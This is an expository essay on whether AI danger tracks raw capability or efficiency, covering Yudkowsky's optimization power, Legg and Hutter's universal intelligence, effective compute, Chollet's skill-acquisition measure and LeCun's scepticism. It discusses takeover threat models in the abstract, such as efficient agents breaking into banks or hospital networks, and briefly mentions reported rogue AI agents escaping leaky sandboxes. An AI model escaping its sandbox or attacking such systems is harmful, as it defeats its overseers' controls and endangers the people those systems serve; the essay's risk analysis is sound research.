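# Efficiency versus raw capability in arguments about AI risk

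## What do "efficiency" and "raw capability" mean?

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often call a system "powerful" without separating raw capability from efficiency. Raw capability is everything a system can achieve with all the resources it has. Efficiency is what it achieves with a given amount of some resource, such as computation, time, data or money. Suppose one AI system finds a flaw in a bank's software after a month on ten thousand chips, and another finds the same flaw in an afternoon on a single chip. The two systems are equally capable of finding that flaw, but the second is far more efficient. The first probably used brute force, which means applying more resources to a simple method instead of using a better one.

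Arguments about AI risk rely on either efficiency or raw capability, and it is not always clear which. The claim that AI systems could take control away from humans may require only that they can do certain things, however inefficiently. The claim that AI could improve itself at runaway speed seems to require that it get more and more out of the same machines. It also matters whether an argument concerns what a system can do now, or what it (or a successor) could do with more hardware or better methods. The single-chip system is no more dangerous to the bank today than its less efficient rival, but it might be much more dangerous with ten thousand chips of its own.

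Some writers also call an agent "efficient" when an observer cannot predict its mistakes in advance, as in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, but the word does not have that meaning here.

### Optimization power in bits

In *Optimization*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring a process's optimization power by how small a target it hits in an enormous space of possibilities. The process can be a mind or something mindless, like natural selection. For example, a car's designer hits a tiny target, because almost every other arrangement of the car's atoms would not be a car, and most ways of rearranging its parts would make it worse.

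To calculate it, rank all the possible outcomes by the process's own preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that came about, and divide by the number of all outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a machine operates a panel of ten two-position switches and ranks the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings from best to worst. Its optimization power depends on the share of settings that are at least as good as the one it reaches. If it reaches the best setting, that share is 1 in 1,024, and the machine has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If it reaches the fourth best, the share is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, which makes 8 bits. The worst setting scores 0 bits, since every setting is at least as good.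 Each additional bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. The measure uses a logarithm because real cases involve enormous numbers. In a follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky remarks that a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The answer depends on a preference ordering and a baseline, both of which somebody has to supply. If the machine's ranking is reversed, the same setting of the switches drops from 10 bits to zero. The baseline is what would have happened with no optimization at all. Counting every setting once assumes that all settings are equally likely. If each switch, left alone, instead springs up 90% of the time, and the best setting is all ten up, then chance alone produces that setting about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the machine gets credit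 for only about 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky thinks people shift the baseline like this without noticing. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would never find it, and he offers this as one reason why people in 2008 could see no progress in working AI programs.

Another problem with preferences is that an observer usually has to guess them. Thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string, and an observer could guess that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's test is to use part of the evidence to infer what the process prefers and how powerful it is, then see whether those two beliefs help to predict the rest. If they don't, there is no reason to treat the process as an optimizer. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. It is an ideal for rougher measures to approximate, so nobody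 can simply read off a chatbot's optimization power in bits.

Even when the figure is exact, it doesn't measure the resources used to reach the result. A machine that tries all 1,024 settings and keeps the best one scores the same 10 bits as a machine that works out the answer. A commenter on the original essay objected that if trials, time and resources aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

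### Power divided by resources

The essay already had a second quantity to meet this kind of complaint. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the bandwidth of its sensors. To him this was bookkeeping on the wrong side of the ledger. He cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that lines of code are something a programmer spends and that managers were wrong to count them as output. Memory and processing power are likewise things a system spends. So Yudkowsky's proposal is to measure optimization power as before and then divide:

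intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky writes, "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization." Suppose each test of a setting on the switch panel uses one unit of resources. The machine that tests every setting gets 10 bits for 1,024 tests, or about 0.01 bits per test. A machine that can learn from each test whether one particular switch is right needs only ten tests, so it gets 1 bit per test. Both have the same optimization power, but the second is about a hundred times as intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense. His own example is natural selection. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers still cannot build, but he calls natural selection stupid by human standards because it used a planet's worth of species to do it.

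The formula doesn't specify which resource goes in the denominator, and the choice can reverse a ranking. If one machine reaches the target in one second using 100 joules of energy and another takes ten seconds using 10 joules, the first is more efficient in time and the second is more efficient in energy. Anyone who claims that one system is more efficient than another therefore needs to say which resource they mean.

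Yudkowsky's follow-up essay also requires intelligence to work across many domains. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else would not qualify, however few resources it used. A rival measure centres on this same requirement but does not divide by resources used, and whether to divide at all is still disputed.

### A measure with no resource term

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy existing definitions of intelligence before settling on their own. A few of the definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treat resources as limited. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition is about making the best use of limited resources, including time, and the AI researcher Pei Wang's requires adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's own definition, the "ability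 to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", doesn't mention resources.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that phrase into mathematics. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. One of their environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. An agent's score is a weighted sum of how it does in every environment of a very large class:

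Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
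- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

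Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a complicated one that takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in only the complicated environment scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in only the simple one scores 0.0625, about 60 times as much. By this reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because the crude program does slightly well in a great many environments and Deep Blue does very well in only one.

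Nobody can compute Υ exactly either, because no program can work out K in general. The length of the shortest program also depends somewhat on which idealized computer is used as the reference. Changing the reference can change which of two agents scores higher, though Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents.

The formula does not include computation. An impossibly large lookup table would score as well as an algorithm that behaved identically, and Legg and Hutter accept this: "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". The score does depend indirectly on how much experience an agent needs. An agent that takes many turns to learn a game may lose reward in the meantime, so quick learners tend to score higher, and Legg and Hutter say that a quick learner could be thought of as "data efficient".

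They do call it a key goal of AI research to find the algorithms that give the most intelligence per unit of computation. So they and Yudkowsky both recognise a total and a ratio, and much of their disagreement is over which to call "intelligence". In the terms used here, optimization power and Υ both measure raw capability, optimization power for a single outcome and Υ across many environments. Dividing either by a resource gives an efficiency.

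### Compute, and what a better method is worth

The resource that gets the most attention in present-day AI is compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the calculation used to make a model, and inference compute is the calculation used each time someone runs it.

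Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant, among other things. Pretraining is usually measured by pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

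A common rule of thumb for a pretraining run is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model and D is the number of pieces of text (tokens) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For some years, pretraining used nearly all training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts its share at 90–99% when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later training, for generating artificial training data and for using one model to teach another, so a figure for "training compute" depends on which of these it includes.

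Inference compute complicates the idea of raw capability because a model's measured capability depends on how much compute it can use. Testers normally cap the compute for each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models with much higher caps, and *More compute, more capability* reports that raising them changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field appeared to be moving. A score from a tightly capped test may therefore fall well short of what the same model can do with all the compute its owner could give it.

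Compute is the amount of computation developers use, and algorithmic efficiency is how little of it a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a reference method. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call a method twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a benchmark with half the compute. Using over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in pretraining had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

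Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, and A is a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 for the reference method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses A in this way to convert training compute into effective compute. An early version of the idea, in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compares the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 until they could do the same things. In the table below, the developer starts with 10²⁴ FLOP and the reference method.

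| Change | C (FLOP) | A | E = A × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| Ten times the hardware | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| A method ten times as efficient | 10²⁴ | 10 | 10²⁵ |
| Both | 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ |

The two middle rows end with the same effective compute. If effective compute were all that mattered, the two models would perform equally well, and nobody could tell from their test scores which developer had bought more chips and which had found a more efficient method.

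The equation's weakest simplification is treating A as one fixed number. A new method may improve a small model only slightly and a large one a great deal, so a figure like "tenfold better" applies to a particular scale. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply that it could be only 20-fold for very small training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

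*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute and lists further problems with it. Some calculations must happen in sequence, so extra chips do not speed them up. Better methods may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new ones possible, and a single multiplier cannot separate the two effects. This last problem seems the most serious for questions of risk. A method that cuts the compute needed for an existing ability tenfold makes that ability available to more people, but it need not produce a system that can do anything new. *GATE* still uses the concept as a useful enough abstraction, which seems fair as long as nobody mistakes E for capability itself.

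Equal effective compute today also doesn't imply equal effective compute later. If the developers in the two middle rows each get ten times their current compute, both rise to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. If both instead have 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute, the one with the better method reaches 10²⁷ and the other reaches 10²⁶. If the better method leaks, the developer with more hardware rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ without buying more chips, and the developer that invented the method gains nothing.

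## Does danger follow total power or power per unit of resource?

Suppose one system achieves a great deal with enormous resources and another achieves slightly less with very few. Which is more dangerous depends on whether danger follows total power or efficiency. According to what may be called the total-power thesis, systems that can bring about the same outcomes with their current resources are equally dangerous, however large those resources are. According to the efficiency thesis, danger depends on how much a system achieves per unit of resource, because that determines what it would do if somebody gave it more, though the thesis leaves open whether anybody will.

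The two theses can disagree because total power and power per unit of resource vary separately. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) puts them on separate axes. It defines capability as "adaptive reach", the average chance that a system reaches its goal across some chosen range of environments, regardless of the resources it uses.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* defines intelligence as power per unit of resource but ties danger to total power. He writes that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if you insist that it isn't really intelligent. Conversely, an AI with a weak ability to steer the future can do little harm or good.

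The total-power thesis has to be about outcomes, because bits of optimization power are a poor guide to harm. In the comments under another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader imagines a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of harmless code can achieve it. Another reader imagines an AI whose only aim is that a particular coin shouldn't land heads. Achieving this counts as about one bit of optimization, even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its search for any surviving coin.

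A system's total power also depends on its access to the world, not just its ability to think. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools. Even a fairly limited system can matter a great deal if it runs something critical.

### Hanson's objection to the ratio

Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by resources again in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which he published on 28 October 2008. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He wanted a production function, the economist's term for a rule that gives a system's output on a task from its various inputs and features:

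output = F(compute, memory, data, time, design, …)

With such a function, one can ask how much the output rises when one input rises and the others stay the same. This might be better than a ratio. Dividing a bakery's loaves by its "resources", for example, would mean adding ovens to flour. The owner couldn't work out what another oven would be worth even from the number of loaves per oven, since there may be no baker free to use it.

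In his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing optimization power by resources is "a very naive method". He gives the example of one mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The formula ranks them as equals because both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thinks the second mind is probably better designed.

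Suppose one mind achieves a 40-bit result with a trillion operations and another achieves an 80-bit result with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but they could differ greatly in ability. A 40-bit result turns up about once in a trillion random tries, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind might be no better than blind guessing. With two trillion operations, guessing would still reach only about 41 bits. An 80-bit result turns up about once in 10²⁴ tries, so guessing would need about half a trillion times as many operations as the second mind used.

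Yudkowsky still wanted resources to count somehow, so that natural selection wouldn't come out looking as intelligent as human engineers. What he was really after, he decided, was an ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of minds unranked. A commenter saw that the example doesn't contain enough information to rank even its own two minds:

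| | With 1 trillion operations | With 2 trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| First mind | 40 bits | unknown |
| Second mind | unknown | 80 bits |

The second mind might need two trillion operations to work at all. The first would then be better on a small budget, but the second might be better on a large one, so neither would rank above the other overall. The commenter suggested adding "scalability", meaning how well a mind can use extra resources. The efficiency thesis depends on scalability, which a ratio taken at one budget doesn't measure.

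Yudkowsky does not accept that production functions solve the problem either. The rate at which output rises with an input is also one quantity divided by another, and he asks whether dividing this way is much less naive. Division suits interchangeable things like tonnes of steel, but a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Economists get around this by using market prices, but then the traders who set those prices do the valuing. An observer also can't easily find prices inside a mind. If a mind will give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory might be worth twice as much, or the mind might just use its processors badly. He ends by calling his own division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and asks economists for something better.

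Hanson's position seems stronger on questions of danger. Forecasting what a system will do with more resources requires at least a rough production function, even if one is hard to draw up. Yudkowsky's objections mostly concern defining intelligence for any possible mind, but someone worried about a particular AI system can usually name the task and the resource.

Another example from the 2008 comments compares an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level with an AI on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level using a thousandth of the resources. The phone's AI has by far the better ratio of intelligence to resources, but the commenter argued that people would still call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent, and on their current hardware it is also the more capable. If the phone's program ran on the supercomputer, its level would depend on how much it gained from the extra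 resources, which can't be determined from the ratio. If each tenfold increase in resources adds half a grade, the program rises to 3.5 and overtakes its rival. If each tenfold increase adds only a tenth of a grade, it reaches 2.3 and stays behind.

### Two agents with equal power and unequal costs

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a clearer example in 2012. Two agents have about equal optimization power, meaning they are about equally able to shape the world to their preferences, but one needs far more resources to do it. The agent that needs fewer resources seems to be acting more intelligently.

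Muehlhauser used the case again in 2013, in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*. He first explains that he prefers to define intelligence by performance because people usually care whether an AI can perform well enough to replace human workers, or to improve itself without human help. They care much less whether it does so by brute force or by some subtler route. He then introduces the two agents and suggests Yudkowsky's ratio as a definition of "intelligence". Dividing by resources changes which agent counts as more intelligent, but people's reasons for caring about performance stay the same.

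The same wording had already drawn an objection to a draft of the 2012 paper, which listed increased computational resources among the advantages an AI could have. A reader of the *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion* objected that, under the draft's own definition, extra computing raises only optimization power, not intelligence. The reader was right about the definition, but an AI that gains ten times the hardware may well become more dangerous even if the definition doesn't count it as more intelligent.

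The two agents are equally dangerous with respect to any single outcome that both have the resources to bring about. A person whose savings are stolen loses the same amount however much electricity the hacker used. But resources spent on one goal are no longer available for another. Suppose the less efficient agent needs its whole budget to break into one bank, and the more efficient agent needs a hundredth of the same budget. Either could break into any one of a hundred banks, but only the more efficient agent could break into all of them. The total-power thesis still holds if "the same outcomes" means everything a system could do together on its actual budget. Efficiency then matters today as well as in forecasts, because it helps determine how much a fixed budget can achieve.

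### Natural selection, a wasteful optimizer

Natural selection has great total power but very poor efficiency. Yudkowsky says it has had 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and thinks human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. He explains the difference using a smooth slope, which natural selection moves along in small steps by testing nearby variants, while a human can look at how steep the slope is and how it curves, and leap ahead.

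Evolution is inefficient, but it has produced smallpox and the malaria parasite. The number of failed variants that came before them doesn't affect how ill a patient gets, so the thesis that danger follows total power is right in this case.

The efficiency thesis helps explain why people can sometimes outpace natural selection, which gains little information from each trial. Vaccination, for example, had wiped out smallpox within two centuries of the first vaccine. Bacteria are harder to outpace because they multiply so fast that natural selection can produce drug resistance even though nearly all its trials fail. Efficiency determines how many resources a process needs to become dangerous, so poor efficiency offers little protection when the process already has enough.

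A process's efficiency may also change. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out that natural selection has produced better ways of searching, such as sexual reproduction. A forecast that multiplies current efficiency by future resources could therefore be too low.

Natural selection also shows that a wasteful process can produce something efficient. It took billions of years to produce the human brain, which can learn to ride a bicycle in an afternoon. Yudkowsky warns against confusing the properties of a system with those of whatever produced it, and points out that Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players. Likewise, an inefficient training process doesn't show that the trained system will be inefficient or weak.

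### AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation

Unlike anything in biology, AIXI is perfect at what it does, but nobody can build it. It would get the highest possible score on Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. On each turn, it would consider every environment it might be in, given everything that has happened so far, with more weight on simpler ones. It would then take the action with the greatest expected reward across the possible futures. No computer can do this, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would take far too much computation. Researchers have built computable approximations, but these are different and much weaker agents.

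AIXI would be extraordinarily capable if it could run. Legg and Hutter report a proof that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. But it would use unlimited computation, and any finite achievement divided by infinite computation is zero. Yudkowsky's ratio would therefore give AIXI the lowest possible rating despite its capability.

Legg and Hutter argue similarly that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is unavoidable, it constrains every real machine anyway, so the definition needn't mention it. If it isn't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

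AIXI threatens nobody because it needs unlimited computation, which nobody has, and a defender of the efficiency thesis could cite this in reply. But the total-power thesis also implies that AIXI is harmless, since it achieves nothing with the resources anyone could actually give it. AIXI looks powerful but harmless only if "power" means what a system would do with resources that don't exist.

The argument that limits are superfluous has one weakness when applied to danger. Υ scores an agent in turns, and the environment stays the same until the agent moves, so an agent that took a century over every decision would score no lower for it. People defending a computer network against that agent would have plenty of time to switch it off. The outcomes that matter for danger have deadlines, and an agent with a high Υ could miss them.

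### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but with a different resource on the bottom of the fraction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he calls it "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

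- Skill is how well the system ends up performing the task.
- Generalization difficulty is how far good performance on new cases departs from what was enough in training.
- Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

Chollet measures generalization difficulty, prior knowledge and experience relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. He averages the result over possible courses of training and over all tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

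Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The quick learner needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 on Chollet's measure of intelligence. The slow learner needs 1.1 and scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. The quick learner therefore counts as four times as intelligent, although both can now do the task equally well.

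Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by training data and built-in knowledge because developers with unlimited data, or enough built-in knowledge, can make a system perform well at almost any task they know about in advance. He therefore separates the learning process from the program it produces. He calls a method for training game-playing networks an "intelligent system" and the finished network only a "skill program". According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

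Chollet's formula leaves out compute. He considers only efficiency with information, and lists computation, time, energy and risk as things that other definitions could include. A learner that needed very few examples could score very well even if it used a power station's worth of electricity. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test in his series, which instead measures how many actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment, compared with humans. A system that blindly tries many options therefore scores badly.

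Chollet's measure is not a theory of danger, and he doesn't present it as the only true definition of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) shows what it leaves out, using a language model that reliably answers some class of problems. If the model's internal values are frozen and it is made fully deterministic, it can no longer learn anything, but it still answers the problems, so it is intelligent in that domain by the paper's definition. If the problems were how to break into hospital networks, the model could still endanger hospitals despite scoring zero for learning.

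According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), defining intelligence by performance can set the bar for artificial general intelligence so low that existing systems pass trivially. A definition based on acquiring skills can err the other way and measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. The paper notes that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do very badly on unfamiliar puzzles. Someone who saw only one of those results could easily overestimate or underestimate what the system can do.

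### From "it learns inefficiently" to "it is not a threat"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is one of the best-known critics of arguments about AI risk. In 2024 he called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S.", and Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* also reports his earlier remark that people should build something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports a February 2026 speech in which he granted that AI can pass the bar exam and excel at mathematical olympiads, but said that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. By October he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

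LeCun has several reasons for his view, but these remarks suggest a simple argument that today's systems learn inefficiently, so they lack something central to intelligence, and therefore they are not a threat. The first step is sound if intelligence means what Chollet means by it. The second is much less secure, because it infers what a system can do with its skills from how it acquired them.

Even if danger depends on total power, learning efficiency matters, because slow learning reduces what a system can achieve when experience is scarce. A system trying to take control away from people would face opponents who keep changing the situation, and it could not practise the contest thousands of times. If it needed thousands of examples to cope with each change, it would probably lose as soon as people tried something new. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008 about a tiger, which can kill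 an unprepared person in a pit but has no defence against someone who comes back with poisoned meat.

The best reply is that the system may have done its learning already. Its developers supplied the examples during training, so it has the skills by the time it is used. A law graduate who needed six years to learn what others learned in three can still win a case. Many harmful acts also require little that is new. Plenty of software has the kinds of flaws that programmers have known about for decades, and finding them depends more on skills the system already has, the existing roads in Chollet's analogy, than on its ability to learn new ones.

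LeCun's own exceptions strengthen this reply. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, except in mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (Park (2026), in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*). Software is a large exception, because a system that is good at it might be able to attack banks, hospitals and power companies without learning to drive.

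Some critics similarly infer that AI will stay weak because, for many algorithms, somewhat larger problems take vastly more computing. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this ignores the possibility of adding more resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return. In chess, for instance, a player who sees only slightly further than an opponent may win nearly every game. Steep growth in computing needs therefore doesn't show that AI will be weak, unless critics also show that the available resources are too limited to cause the harm in question.

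Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run systems they don't fully trust. LeCun may well be right about the cause, but an agent can escape through a leak however many examples it needed in training. Better sandboxes would reduce the danger by reducing the agent's access, without changing how efficiently it learns.

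Inferring safety from inefficiency works best for threats that require learning quickly from little experience. For other threats, it is better to test the harmful skill directly, with a realistic budget. A poor result would still describe the system in its current form.

LeCun also makes forecasts, which need separate support. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he thinks large language models are a dead end. In Hanson's terms, he is claiming that their production function flattens out, so more resources will not get them much further. The driving comparison doesn't establish this, because it measures learning at one point, not how performance changes with more resources. He also said in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building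 jets. Those arguments could hold even for a system that learned very quickly.

They may have to, because LeCun left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen. He wants robots that can do things nobody trained them to do. If he succeeds, the complaint that AI learns inefficiently will no longer be true or reassuring. Other developers could then apply the better method to the chips and data they already own. If it needed a hundredth of the experience that current methods do, a developer with today's data could train a system far more capable than today's without buying new hardware.

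## How far can brute force make up for inefficiency?

A developer without a better method can still buy more chips or run the old method for longer. On some problems, a thousand times as much computation turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, but on others it makes almost no difference.

### What blind search costs

Brute force does worst in blind search, which tries options at random and learns nothing from its failures. An outcome scores b bits of optimization power if one option in 2^b is at least as good. Each random try therefore has a 1 in 2^b chance of doing that well, and the search needs about 2^b tries on average. Conversely, a machine that makes N random tries and keeps the best gets about this much:

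optimization power from blind search ≈ log₂ N bits

The true average is slightly higher, by just under one bit, because some searches get lucky. Each further bit doubles the cost.

| Bits | Random tries needed, on average | Time at a billion tries per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about 10 more bits in the same time. It would finish the 40-bit search in about a second, but the 80-bit search would still take 38,000 years.

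Suppose the 80 bits are the positions of 80 switches on a lock. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief can only search blindly. If it also clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the thief can set the switches one at a time and needs at most about 80 tests. The correct setting is equally rare in both cases, so opening either lock scores 80 bits, but the clicks reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 10²².

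Partial feedback also helps a great deal. If the lock shows when each block of ten switches is set correctly, the thief needs at most 1,024 tests for each of eight blocks, or 8,192 in all. An AI agent writing a large program benefits in a similar way when it can test each part separately. If it learns only whether the finished program works, a small chance of error in each part can make success very rare.

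Sometimes the structure of a problem makes search unnecessary. A few lines of code can produce ten million identical binary digits, but random guessing would need about 2^9,999,999 tries. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised this example and compared it with producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Far more strings would pass as songs, so the song scores fewer bits, but producing it takes much more work.

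Yudkowsky replied that the matching digits are the harder task for someone who submits random strings to a tester and cannot see how it works. A commenter agreed, provided the tester only passes or fails each string. If the tester instead graded how close each attempt came, the matching digits would again be the easier task. The number of bits therefore measures how much work a blind search takes, and a searcher with feedback or insight may need to do almost none of that work.

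### Searching through programs

Yudkowsky also explained why the matching digits seem so easy. A very short program produces them, so anyone going through possible programs from the shortest upwards would soon come across it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin had turned this idea into a general method in 1973. Levin search works on any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If some program of ℓ bits would find and check an answer in t steps, Levin search takes at most about

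2^ℓ × t steps

The factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem becomes, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible program for every such problem, apart from a constant factor. But that factor is enormous, because the search still guesses blindly, though it now guesses programs instead of answers. The factor is about a billion for a 30-bit program, which a fast computer might manage. For a 1,000-bit program, about as long as 125 characters of text, it is about 10³⁰¹.

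Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps per turn. Each program estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate, and on each turn it follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates it can verify. But it needs about t × 2^l steps per turn. Matching even a 1,000-bit agent would therefore take more steps than any physical computer could perform, which makes AIXItl as harmless in practice as AIXI.

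### Does complexity put a ceiling on AI?

Complexity theory studies how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. With three billion users, there are more than 10^2,000 such groups.

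Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

The argument that such problems will keep AI weak appears in the work of the writer Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in its missing steps:

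1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve belong to these hard classes.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five are true, even the best AI would change little. Naam gives a numerical version of this argument. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself to get a mind at 100% of its level, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation.

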